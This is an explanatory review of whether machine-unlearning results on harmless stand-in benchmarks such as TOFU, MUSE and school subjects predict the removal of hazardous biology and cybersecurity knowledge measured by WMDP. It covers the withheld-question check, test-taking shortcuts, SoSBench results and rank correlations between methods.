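# Do unlearning results on harmless stand-ins predict results on dangerous knowledge?

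## What unlearning is and why it is tested on harmless stand-ins

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. Interest in it began with privacy, because laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their personal data erased, and a model may have memorized that data during training. Copyright disputes brought a second use. More recently, researchers have applied it to knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network.

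Most tests of unlearning methods use a stand-in, which is harmless material that takes the place of dangerous knowledge. Stand-ins include biographies of invented authors, the Harry Potter novels, school physics, a category of photographs, and biology questions that experts have screened. Papers often call such material a "proxy". How useful these tests are for safety depends on transfer, the degree to which a result on a stand-in also holds for the dangerous knowledge.

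### How a model learns, and how researchers try to undo it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, a long first training run on a huge amount of general text, much of it from the web. Pretraining adjusts the network's numerical weights to improve its predictions, and in doing so stores facts from the text in them. Fine-tuning is a much shorter, later run on a small set of chosen examples, which developers use to teach a style of answering, a skill or new facts. Pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge may not be equally easy to remove. This matters for unlearning tests that use invented facts, because those facts usually enter a model only through fine-tuning.

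A model's weights don't contain a list of facts from which a developer could delete one. The sure way to remove the effect of some text is to retrain the whole model without it, which is too expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods try to achieve a similar result more cheaply. They usually start with a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which contains the knowledge to keep.

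Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse: it changes the weights so that the model's error on the forget set rises. Gradient difference does the same while keeping the error on the retain set low. With $L$ for the average error, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, write the quantity to minimize as

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(\text{forget set}) + L(\text{retain set}).$$

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a text. On forget-set text, RMU pushes the activations at one layer toward a fixed random direction and makes them abnormally large, so that later layers can make little use of them. On other text, it keeps the activations close to their original values. Data filtering instead leaves chosen material out of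 the training data, so that the model never learns it.

### How a test works

A test of unlearning needs to measure performance on both the forget set, where it should fall, and the retain set, where it should hold steady. Either score alone would mislead, since ruining a model is an easy way to make it forget. Maini and colleagues saw models produce gibberish on all of their test sets after only two passes of unlearning. Researchers usually call the loss of knowledge or ability that a developer wanted to keep collateral damage. Many look for it more widely with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school and professional subjects.

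Unlearning damages some of the knowledge a model is meant to keep more than the rest. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove knowledge of ten invented authors from a model, its answers about the remaining invented authors got much worse, its answers about real authors got worse by less, and its knowledge of general world facts hardly changed. They took this as a sign of entanglement, the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share structure inside a model. Entanglement is one reason to doubt that results on a stand-in will predict results on dangerous knowledge, because the knowledge related to an invented novelist is very different from the knowledge related to a branch of virology.

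Some experimenters also train the unlearned model a little further to see whether the missing knowledge returns. A quick return suggests that the method hid the knowledge rather than removing it. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) say in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that tests should cover, among other things, resistance to relearning and whether the forgetting extends to other wordings of the same material. They consider the simple scores useful for tracking progress but unsuitable where people would rely on unlearning for safety.

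### Why researchers use stand-ins

A public set of questions and answers that directly covered weapon-making would also help people make weapons, and Li and colleagues give this as their reason for not building one. US export controls also restrict the release of some technical information about weapons, and the team had its questions assessed against those rules, with outside counsel, before publishing them.

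A laboratory could instead keep its test private. According to Li and colleagues, AI developers had mostly done this with their evaluations of weapons knowledge, which were also manual and limited to a few specific scenarios. But outsiders cannot repeat a private test, use it to evaluate a rival method, or find its mistakes.

Invented facts let researchers compare an unlearned model directly with one that never learned the forget set. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on all of the invented facts and another copy on all of them except the forget set. They then apply unlearning to the first copy and check whether it behaves like the second. Maini and colleagues ran all of their experiments on two graphics cards. Making the same comparison for pretrained knowledge would require finding every relevant document in the pretraining data and repeating the pretraining without them.

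They describe the restriction to facts learned only in fine-tuning as a limitation "by design", which they accepted so that they could control how much the model has seen. That control is missing in the case that worries people, where the knowledge came from pretraining and nobody knows quite how much of it there was.

### The main stand-ins

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Maini and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write them. A first attempt with a loose prompt produced authors who were mostly born in the 1970s and whose book titles often included "shadows" and "tides", so the team specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' occupations and other attributes in advance. They then fine-tuned models on the whole set. For Llama-2-7B, a measure of overlap between the model's answers and the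 true ones rose from 0.36 to 0.98, showing that the model had not known about these authors before fine-tuning and had learned about them from it.

The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors. For each question about them, Maini and colleagues calculate a "truth ratio", which compares the model's probability for a reworded correct answer with its average probability for several wrong answers. A statistical test then compares the distribution of truth ratios in the unlearned model with that in a model never trained on those authors. If the test finds no significant difference, the unlearned model passes. A separate score measures how much the model still knows about the other invented authors, real authors and world facts. None of the four simple methods they tried passed the forgetting test with two authors to remove. With more authors to remove, the models that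 scored well on forgetting had become unusable.

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models, and researchers still use it. *C$^2$U in RAG* (2026), which adapts TOFU's data for a document-retrieval system, notes that the facts to remove and the facts to keep are both tightly bound to the identity of the author they describe. Knowledge of a scientific field is not tied to one person's identity in this way.

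**Books and news.** *MUSE* (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation; Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text. The news half randomly divides BBC articles published after August 2023 into articles to forget, articles to keep and articles the model never sees. In the books half, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about it, so a method has to remove the novels without removing what the encyclopedia covers. The news forget set holds about 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 150,000 for TOFU.

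Three of the six criteria reflect the interests of the person who wants the text removed. The model should not reproduce the text word for word, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three reflect the interests of the company running the model. The model should remain generally useful, and the method should handle both large removals and successive requests. Lee and colleagues tried eight methods. Most reduced memorization to some degree, but only one avoided severely leaking the fact that the model had trained on the text. The benchmark is still used, for instance in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026).

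**School subjects.** Li and colleagues also built tests for economics, law and physics. They take the forget text from openly licensed textbooks and score the model on MMLU questions. To see whether the damage spreads, they also test a closely related subject, such as mathematics for physics or econometrics for economics. Unlike TOFU, these tests involve real knowledge that the model learned in its original training. However, the team chose subjects that overlap relatively little with the rest of MMLU. These subjects are therefore probably easier to remove cleanly than virology, which overlaps with ordinary biology and medicine.

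**Object classes in image models.** An image classifier sorts pictures into categories. The experimenter picks one category as the forget set and checks whether the model loses it and still sorts the others correctly. With models that generate images, experimenters try to stop the model from drawing one kind of object, and the result may then guide efforts to remove violent or sexual content. Work on classifiers came before much of the work on language models and supplied some of its methods. Li and colleagues compared RMU with three other methods, two of which they had to adapt from image classification to text.

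**Screened questions about hazardous fields.** The stand-in closest to real danger is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than 200,000 US dollars, after first working out how an attacker might use a language model in each field. (The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, an announcement of the first release, gives 4,157 questions and an earlier unlearning method called CUT, which RMU later replaced.)

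Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three hazard levels: green, yellow and red. Green is general knowledge worth keeping, such as basic cell biology or the definition of ransomware. Red is knowledge that would directly enable an attack, such as how to make a biological weapon or disable a power grid. Yellow lies between them and includes expert-level virology and the groundwork for finding software vulnerabilities. All WMDP questions test yellow knowledge. Li and colleagues aim to measure and remove yellow knowledge, hoping that this also removes red knowledge and leaves green knowledge intact.

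That hope depends on how the yellow questions relate to the red knowledge. The team looked for "precursors, neighbors, and components" of it. A precursor is something a person would need to learn before the dangerous knowledge. The team's example is research on enhanced pathogens, which comes before the development of new viruses. Neighbors are questions in the same area that fall just short of the sensitive ones. The team used them in chemistry, where questions on a single topic vary widely in hazard. Components are parts of a dangerous whole, such as the working pieces of a cyberweapon. Each relation involves its own assumption. Removing a component may disable the whole even if the model still has every other part, whereas removing a neighbor helps only if the removal spreads to the red knowledge.

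After the questions were written, experts flagged those they thought sensitive, and the team dropped them. Two more experts then checked every biology and chemistry question. The team kept 122 of the withheld biology questions as a private set, which let it check the public questions against more dangerous ones.

WMDP also differs from TOFU in the text used for unlearning. For biology, RMU trains on scientific papers that Li and colleagues used to write the test questions, and for cybersecurity, it trains on passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. It does not train on the questions themselves, so unlearning succeeds only if the forgetting spreads from a sample of text to a whole field. The questions have four options, so a model that guesses scores 25%. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but they do not take a high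 score as proof of danger, since a model may know the separate facts and still be unable to combine them into a plan.

### One word for two goals

These benchmarks do not all test the same thing. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for cases where the forget set is exactly specified and success means that the result is close to indistinguishable from a model retrained without that data. TOFU meets this standard because it compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, although several later papers have used TOFU without the comparison. MUSE meets it in part, because its privacy criterion refers to a retrained model but its memorization scores simply treat lower as better. WMDP does not meet it, because its target is a field rather than a defined portion of the training data. In their view, WMDP measures how far a method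 has suppressed an ability.

Their case rests on the fact that someone has to decide where a dangerous topic ends. A developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making could mean only the step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of chemistry, and inspecting the training data won't settle which. Others would rather keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning". Yoon and colleagues accept this as a reasonable compromise if each qualifier has its own standard of evidence.

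Unlearning methods also differ in their aim. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classes gradient ascent and its variants as attempts to remove knowledge, and RMU as an attempt to suppress it. It adds that, according to a growing body of research, many methods meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it in practice. Barez and colleagues distinguish removing particular data from controlling a capability. They think controlling a capability is much harder, because a model may rebuild a dangerous ability from harmless knowledge it has kept.

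The disagreement over what "unlearning" means affects how benchmarks score it. On TOFU the target is the behavior of a model that never saw the facts, and on WMDP the ideal score is near 25%. But a model that had never read a hazardous paper might still beat 25% by reasoning from general biology. If so, a method that perfectly reproduced such a model would look incomplete on WMDP and score worse than one that damaged everything the model knew near the topic. Some disagreement between the two benchmarks could therefore come from the scoring rather than from differences in the knowledge being removed.

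### Three senses of "predict"

The strictest claim is that scores carry over, so that a method that brings accuracy on the stand-in down to chance does the same on the dangerous material. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release would want this kind of prediction. It makes sense only when both tests use the same scale, as two sets of multiple-choice questions do. A truth-ratio score on invented authors can't be compared in this way with a percentage on WMDP.

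A weaker claim is that the ranking of methods carries over. Suppose one method cuts accuracy on a stand-in from 80% to 30% and another cuts it only to 50%, while on dangerous material the same methods leave accuracy at 50% and 65%. Researchers could then identify the better method from the stand-in results, but those results would badly overstate how well it works on dangerous material. That may be enough for a researcher choosing which method to develop further. Testing whether rankings carry over requires running several methods on both kinds of material.

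Prediction can also mean that the same failures appear in both settings, even if the scores or the ranking of methods differ. For example, a method might damage neighbouring subjects in both, or lose its effect in both once someone trains the model further. Failure on a stand-in is safer to generalize from than success. If a method cannot cleanly remove knowledge of a few invented authors that the model learned about only in fine-tuning, there is little reason to trust it with virology, but removing that knowledge successfully would not show that the method works on virology too.

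## Direct checks of proxy biosecurity questions against more dangerous ones

The most direct way to find out whether a stand-in predicts results on dangerous knowledge is to test the same unlearned model on both. Few researchers can do this because few have a set of dangerous questions. Li and colleagues had one because, when they built WMDP, they withheld 122 biology questions from the public benchmark. Their comparison of the two sets is the only published check of its kind.

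### The comparison with 122 withheld questions

The team wrote the withheld and public questions through the same process, working from a single account of how someone might develop a biological weapon. It later tested the same models on both sets in the same format. Each prompt contains a question with four options and no worked examples, and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. If the public questions are a good proxy, a model's accuracy on the two sets should be about equal, both before and after unlearning.

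Li and colleagues ran the comparison on two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. On the public biology questions, unlearning cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% and Yi-34B's from 76.3% to 30.9%. Random guessing would score 25%. For the withheld questions, the team plots the accuracies but describes them in the text only as "similar" to the public ones, both before and after unlearning. The team concludes that WMDP is "a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge".

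The details differ between versions of the paper. The first version has 1,520 biology questions and uses CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), the method that RMU later replaced. CUT records how a model's activations differ between prompts that describe it as a novice in a topic and prompts that describe it as an expert. It then pushes the activations on forget-set text in the novice direction. The conference version has 1,273 biology questions and uses RMU, which pushes the activations in a random direction instead. The scores above are for CUT. A revised text of the paper describes the check with RMU and names only Zephyr-7B, but it draws the same conclusion from the same number of withheld questions. So two closely related methods gave the same broad result on one model, and CUT also gave it on a second model.

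This result is evidence of transfer. Neither method trains on the benchmark's questions, public or withheld, yet accuracy fell on both sets. If unlearning had removed only the facts in the public questions, accuracy on the withheld ones would have stayed near its starting point. Both sets use the same scale, so the result also bears on the strictest sense of prediction, in which the scores themselves carry over.

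### How much 122 questions can show

A test with 122 questions gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. For a true accuracy $p$ and $n$ questions, about 95% of measured scores fall within $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ of $p$. Assuming that Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the withheld questions after unlearning was the same as on the public ones, the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.293 \times 0.707}{122}} \approx 0.081,$$

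or about 8 percentage points either way. The same calculation for the 1,520 public questions gives a margin of 2.3 points.

The drop from about 65% to about 29% is too large for chance to explain, since it is roughly three times the margin of error on the difference between two scores from question sets of this size. The margin matters much more for judging whether any dangerous knowledge is left. A measured score of 29% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between 21% and 37%. A model that knew the answers to one sixth of the questions and guessed the rest would score 37.5% on average, so the check could easily miss that much remaining knowledge. This may not matter to a researcher comparing methods, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release would want a much tighter bound.

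The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If several came from one scientific paper, a model that retained the paper's content would tend to get all of them right, and the real margin would be wider than 8 points.

The team wrote the 122 withheld questions for a public benchmark and then decided not to publish them, so the questions don't represent dangerous biology as a whole. Li and colleagues say that some areas of biology cannot appear in an open benchmark, and they chose areas where publication seemed unlikely to add much risk. They deliberately wrote no further questions for one stage of their account of a biological attack. The most dangerous topics may therefore be missing from both the withheld and public sets.

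The line between the two sets also depended on what individual experts considered risky. Some withheld questions may be only slightly more sensitive than the public ones. Similar scores would then be expected, and would be weak evidence about much more dangerous knowledge. Even the most sensitive of the 122 withheld questions is a single question with four possible answers, far short of a full set of instructions.

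### What the comparison did not vary

Li and colleagues did not report whether the ranking of unlearning methods on the public questions carries over to the withheld ones, though they had the models to test it. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the public biology questions was 29.3% after CUT, 45.2% after SCRUB, 55.2% after SSD and 59.5% after LLMU. Running the SCRUB, SSD and LLMU models on the withheld questions would have shown whether a method that is half as effective on the stand-in is also half as effective on the more dangerous material. They reported withheld results only for CUT, which gives one before-and-after pair for each model, and any method strong enough to push both scores close to 25% would produce the same agreement.

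Partial removal would be a harder and more useful test, because the two scores have little room to differ when accuracy on both sets is near its minimum. A method that brought the public score down to 45% might leave the withheld score at 45% or at 60%, and any gap would help researchers learn which knowledge is harder to remove.

Both models are also weak by current standards. GPT-4 scored 81.6% on the same public questions when the paper came out, and models have improved much since. A stronger model may be better at working out a missing fact from the general biology it has kept, a possibility that worries Barez and colleagues. The public and withheld scores could then differ more, for instance if the withheld answers were easier to infer from textbook knowledge.

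The biology forget set includes the papers behind the public questions, but Li and colleagues do not say whether it also includes the papers behind the withheld ones. If it does, the models were trained to forget the documents that contain the withheld answers, and the check shows that unlearning works on the documents used for it. That result is useful, but weaker than showing that forgetting spreads from less dangerous to more dangerous knowledge. A clean test would keep the sources of the withheld questions out of the forget set.

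The team built the cybersecurity forget set differently, by searching GitHub for passages on the benchmark's topics. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the public cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%, about chance. It may have removed a connected body of knowledge, as WMDP's designers hoped, or it may have made the model bad at anything that looks like computer security.

The same doubt applies to biology, because CUT also lowered accuracy on MMLU's ordinary virology questions to about chance. A method that removes knowledge of introductory virology will probably remove knowledge of more dangerous virology too. The check would be stronger evidence for the proxy if CUT had lowered the score on the withheld questions without damaging ordinary virology knowledge.

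Forgetting spread from one set of biology questions to a more sensitive set, but hardly at all to chemistry, another hazardous field. Li and colleagues tried to remove the models' knowledge of biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, because they were unsure that removing chemistry knowledge would be worth the harm to general ability. Accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions fell only slightly, from 44.2% to 40.5% in Zephyr-7B and from 54.4% to 50.2% in Yi-34B. A developer could not infer from success in biology that a model had also lost hazardous chemistry knowledge.

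### Answering without knowing

All of this assumes that accuracy on WMDP measures knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats removed, and needed a reliable way to measure the difference. They found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the public biology questions right.

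Zephyr-7B's original score of 65.5% is about 40 points above guessing but only about 20 points above the longest-answer rule. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the benchmark, which is 4 points above the rule. At that level, we can't tell from a score on the full set of questions whether a model has some knowledge of the field or has learned how people write multiple-choice tests.

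After unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 29.3%, much lower than someone who knew no biology would score by always choosing the longest answer. The model may never have used answer length as a clue. But if it had, unlearning not only removed facts but also disturbed the model's ordinary way of handling a question. Setting 25% as the target score creates this problem.

The withheld questions probably have the same weakness, because they came from the same process. Writers tend to make the correct answer more detailed and careful than the wrong ones, and they would have had no reason to do this less in the questions that experts later flagged. Part of the agreement between the two sets could therefore come from a shared writing style.

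O'Brien and colleagues made two subsets of the public biology questions to reduce the problem. For the first, they showed three other language models the four options without the question, and dropped every question that all three still answered correctly. This removed 405 of the 1,273 questions, leaving 868. If the models had been guessing independently, all three would have been right on only about 20. Some of the dropped questions may have been good ones, because a model that knows the subject can sometimes recognize a true statement without seeing the question.

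The second subset has 1,076 questions and uses a fill-in ("cloze") format. The experimenters give the model each question without the list of options, measure the probability it assigns to each possible answer as a continuation, and adjust for the answer's length. They count the answer with the highest adjusted probability as the model's choice. They left out questions that make sense only with all the options in view, such as those with an "all of the above" answer. This format is harder because the model can't compare the answers and eliminate the weak ones.

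The safeguards ranked differently in the two formats. Besides data filtering, O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method applied after training that works somewhat like RMU. It pushes a model's activations away from their original direction on hazardous text and keeps them as they were on harmless text. Models with circuit breaking scored slightly lower than filtered models in the multiple-choice format, and so looked safer. In the fill-in format, the filtered models scored lower, at about chance level.

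Circuit breaking did better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions but worse on the fill-in questions, even though the models and the field of knowledge were the same. If a change of format alone can reverse a ranking within the public questions, a comparison that uses one format for both the public and withheld sets can't show that the ranking would hold for dangerous knowledge in general.

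The reversal probably occurs because the two safeguards lower the score in different ways. A filtered model lacks the facts but can still compare the four answer options, while a model with circuit breaking has trouble working with the subject at all. Another of the team's experiments supports this explanation. When the researchers gave the models a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well, but those with circuit breaking still tended to fail, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain those failures.

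RMU also works by disturbing activations on hazardous text, so the same may be true of the models in Li and colleagues' check. The low scores on the withheld questions could mean that the models had lost the dangerous knowledge, or that they could no longer process questions about the subject. The difference may not matter much to someone using the model through a chat service, since the model is unhelpful either way. It matters for a model whose weights are public, because further training may undo a disturbance more easily than it can supply missing facts.

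Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training a simple classifier to find the correct answer from the unlearned model's activations. They trained it on half of the public biology and cybersecurity questions and tested it on the other half. It did only slightly better than guessing at every layer, so the answers were not easy to read from the activations. But in a recovery check on a related model, Mistral-7B, further training restored the cybersecurity scores. The training text may have retaught some of the answers, so the recovery does not prove that the model had retained them. Neither test included the withheld biology questions.

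### When training on false documents raises the score

A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues shows how poorly a WMDP score can reflect what a model knows. They reasoned that if leaving out hazardous text makes a model safer, teaching it false information about the same subject might make it safer still. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, rewrite the biology forget set in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert was not meant to notice. In the other, Claude changed the text radically and filled it with references to high-school cell biology. They then mixed these documents into the last phase of training.

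Training filtered models on the false documents often raised their benchmark scores, which should have fallen or stayed the same if the benchmark measured only correct knowledge. The models did seem slightly slower to learn the subject when O'Brien and colleagues later trained them on real hazardous text. Overall, though, they found no convincing evidence that adding the false documents worked better than filtering alone.

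They had not expected this, since an earlier small-scale experiment by researchers at Anthropic had succeeded. They speculate that the false documents made the models more familiar with the vocabulary and concepts of biology, which may have helped the models spot the more plausible option without knowing the fact behind it. They also suspect that rewriting each document separately produced scattered errors rather than a consistent set of false beliefs. A model that reads different errors about a virus in different documents has no single wrong answer to learn.

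Another possibility is that the rewriting left some true statements, so the documents accidentally taught a few correct facts. O'Brien and colleagues say that false text cannot teach correct facts "if done correctly", but it is hard to be sure of that across thousands of documents. Either way, the cleaned questions the team had adopted for its biology tests probably still allowed some shortcuts.

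The experiment matters for unlearning because it separates a field's specific facts from its general language. Forget-set text contains both, and most unlearning methods act on both at once. If familiarity with the language can raise a score without correct facts, losing that familiarity can lower a score while the model still knows some facts. The withheld questions use the same language as the public ones, so scores on both sets would fall together in this case too.

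### Knowing facts and carrying out a task

Li and colleagues find a low score on WMDP reassuring but do not treat a high score as proof of danger. That reassurance depends on low scores coming from missing knowledge. A model that gives wrong answers because its activations are scrambled, or because it has lost a test-taking shortcut, may still have some of the facts.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has memorized a statement may do as well on a question as one that understands the idea behind it. This is a particular risk in biology, where many questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. The researchers suggest writing new questions from papers published after a model's training ended. They also warn that relying on WMDP alone could give "a false sense of model safety", since some dangers may appear only in longer tests that follow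 a task from start to finish.

The paper is less careful earlier on, where it cites the check on withheld questions as a demonstration that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. The check only compares one set of multiple-choice questions with another. It did not test whether a model could plan anything, correct a failed procedure or help a person with a practical task.

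*SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such tasks. It has 3,000 open-ended harmful requests, 500 each in biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The hazardous terms come from laws, regulations and official classifications. GPT-5 judges whether each response breaks a safety policy, and it agreed with human annotators about 85% of the time. Jiang and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B with and without RMU. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-5 judged to be violations.

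| Model | Biology | Chemistry | All six subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 93.0 | 75.0 | 90.3 |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU | 87.0 | 77.8 | 89.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 79.2 | 67.0 | 80.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B with RMU | 57.2 | 65.8 | 77.5 |

The overall improvement was slight, and for Zephyr-7B it could be noise. In both models, all of the improvement came from biology, and violations in the other five subjects combined rose a little. Li and colleagues' unlearning brought Zephyr-7B close to chance on WMDP's questions about hazardous biology, but the RMU version tested in SoSBench still gave a violating response to 87% of the harmful biology requests. Mixtral-8x7B improved by 22 points on biology, so the effect also varied greatly between the two models.

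The judge's instructions count a response as a violation if the model goes along with a harmful request, even if what it says is only partly correct. A model that had lost the facts and confidently made something up would still do badly, so the 87% figure can't be read as the share of cases in which the dangerous knowledge survived. The requests also involve different kinds of task from WMDP's questions. GPT-4.1 rated 56.8% of them as hard to answer, meaning that a good answer would take graduate-level expertise or a professional licence. But it classified 37.1% as writing for a harmful purpose, 24.1% as requests for instructions and only 0.2% as plain factual retrieval, which is what WMDP tests.

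Jiang and colleagues also asked five models whether they knew enough to answer harmless questions about the same scientific terms. In most cases where a model had responded safely to a harmful request, it reported having that knowledge. These self-reports are weak evidence, but they fit the view that SoSBench measures willingness to help more than ability. RMU is meant to remove ability and does not teach a model to refuse. The two benchmarks therefore measure different things, and a good result on WMDP does not predict a good result on SoSBench, even within biology.

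To find out whether unlearning reduces practical help, experts would need to judge how correct and useful responses are before and after unlearning. WMDP has no open-ended answers to judge, and SoSBench does not grade responses on correctness. O'Brien and colleagues note that their multiple-choice biology questions test factual knowledge, whereas real assistance might also involve interpreting images or using software tools. Their filtered models could still use information from a passage in the prompt, so a model with a search tool may not need to remember the facts.

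Some people argue that knowledge is not the main obstacle to a biological attack because materials and equipment are harder to get. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken those obstacles, and that some kinds of knowledge help a person get around them. They add that knowing about more dangerous threats could increase the expected harm even if the practical obstacles remain. Their reply is a good reason to measure knowledge and try to remove it, but neither it nor the 122 withheld questions show how much less capable an attacker would be after a model's WMDP score fell from 65% to 29%.

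## Comparisons of the same methods on harmless and hazardous benchmarks

A researcher choosing between unlearning methods mainly needs to know whether the method that performs best on a harmless stand-in also performs best on hazardous knowledge. The check with withheld biology questions did not compare methods, so the best evidence comes from papers that score several methods on both WMDP and a harmless benchmark. The comparisons are usually there to show that a new method works broadly, and none of the papers discussed here directly measures how well the two rankings agree, so readers have to work that out from the published tables.

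### School subjects and hazardous subjects

The most similar harmless and hazardous benchmarks are the school subjects (physics, law and economics) and WMDP's biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Both groups use four-option questions scored by accuracy, and researchers have tested both on Zephyr-7B.

In an appendix to the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues applied CUT, the forerunner of RMU, to the three school subjects. Guessing scores 25%, so forgetting is measured here as the share of accuracy above 25% that was lost. In economics, accuracy fell from 60.2% to 29.0%, a loss of 89% of the accuracy above chance, which matches the share CUT removed in biology. In physics, law and cybersecurity, accuracy fell to chance or slightly below. For this one method, results on the school subjects predicted forgetting on the hazardous ones well.

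How well the harmless benchmarks predicted collateral damage depended on the subject removed. Removing law cut accuracy on jurisprudence from 71.3% to 32.4%, and removing economics cut econometrics from 45.6% to 36.8%. Removing physics lowered accuracy on mathematics only from 34.6% to 33.5%, though that accuracy was already low. Removing hazardous knowledge with CUT reduced accuracy on ordinary virology to about chance but left college biology almost unchanged. The law results would have been a better warning of the damage to virology than the physics results, which suggested that neighbouring subjects would be largely unaffected.

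A revised version of the paper reports the same test for RMU, which reduced accuracy to 27.0% in physics, 27.8% in law and 27.3% in economics. CUT removed more physics and law knowledge, while RMU removed more economics knowledge, so even closely related methods can rank differently from one school subject to another.

*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on both groups of subjects for seven methods. The paper's own method, HGU, looks for statements a model makes without support from trusted documents, traces them to about 1% of the neurons in each layer, and turns those neurons down. The other six are RMU and five later methods. The table shows average accuracy across the three subjects in each group, so a lower number means more forgetting.

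| Method | School subjects (%) | Hazardous subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| RMU | 27.4 | 28.6 |
| FALCON | 24.8 | 28.1 |
| LUNAR | 23.0 | 27.1 |
| UNLEARN | 21.4 | 26.4 |
| LLM-Eraser | 18.5 | 25.8 |
| RapidUn | 17.3 | 25.1 |
| HGU | 14.7 | 24.4 |

The seven methods rank in the same order in both columns and in each of the six subjects. At face value, this is strong evidence that a ranking on school subjects predicts the ranking on hazardous ones. Scores on school subjects predict hazardous scores much less well. The original model scores about 52% in both groups, and RMU scores similarly in both, but HGU scores almost 10 points lower on the school subjects than on the hazardous ones. The seven methods' scores span about 13 points on the school subjects and only 4 on the hazardous ones.

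Many of the school-subject scores are well below the 25% expected from guessing, which is a problem for the ranking. Even a model that always picked the same letter would score about 25%, and the question sets are too large for chance to explain a score near 15%. A model that scores that low is systematically picking wrong answers, so it must still have some information about which answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues treat lower scores as better even below 25%. If the aim is instead to come as close as possible to 25%, FALCON is the best of the seven methods on school subjects and HGU the worst, while on hazardous subjects RapidUn is best and HGU second. The two rankings are then nearly opposite.

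The perfect agreement is also surprising, given how small the differences between methods are. On the chemistry questions, methods ranked next to each other differ by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, or two or three questions out of 408. With gaps that small, a few methods would normally swap places from one subject to the next, as CUT and RMU do.

The school-subject and hazardous-subject scores also appear to come from different set-ups. Zhang and colleagues probably copied RMU's school-subject scores from Li and colleagues, since the two sets match to the decimal. But their scores for the original Zephyr-7B on hazardous subjects differ from those of Li and colleagues. In chemistry, for example, they report 48.6% instead of 44.2%. They have not released their code, so it is hard for others to find out where the regularity comes from.

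In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues tested five ways of choosing which neurons HGU turns down, using both harmless and hazardous material. This is closer to how a developer would use a stand-in when designing a method. The order was the same on TOFU and WMDP, with random choice worst and the full method best. But random choice left average accuracy on the hazardous subjects at 30.1% while pushing the school subjects down to 18.1%, so someone looking only at the school subjects would have thought it was enough.

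### Working out a rank correlation

Spearman's coefficient measures how well two rankings agree. For $n$ methods, where $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A value of 1 means the same order, $-1$ the reverse order, and 0 no overall tendency either way.

Zhang and colleagues ran five methods on both TOFU and WMDP. GA+KL is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. NPO+KL uses the same penalty with a gentler form of ascent. LLM-Eraser removes selected parts of the network, and RapidUn weights training examples by their influence. Zhang and colleagues developed the fifth method, HGU, themselves. The TOFU scores below are for removing knowledge of 20 invented authors. The combined score averages a forgetting score and a score for what the model has kept. Ranks are in brackets.

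| Method | TOFU, combined | TOFU, forgetting only | WMDP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA+KL | 0.451 (5) | 0.902 (1) | 33.5 (5) |
| NPO+KL | 0.605 (4) | 0.768 (5) | 31.2 (4) |
| LLM-Eraser | 0.703 (3) | 0.812 (4) | 25.8 (3) |
| RapidUn | 0.714 (2) | 0.826 (3) | 25.1 (2) |
| HGU | 0.770 (1) | 0.892 (2) | 24.4 (1) |

With the combined score, every $d$ is zero and $\rho$ is 1. With the forgetting score alone, GA+KL moves from last place to first and each of the others drops one place. The differences are then 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 20, and

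$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 20}{5 \times 24} = 0.$$

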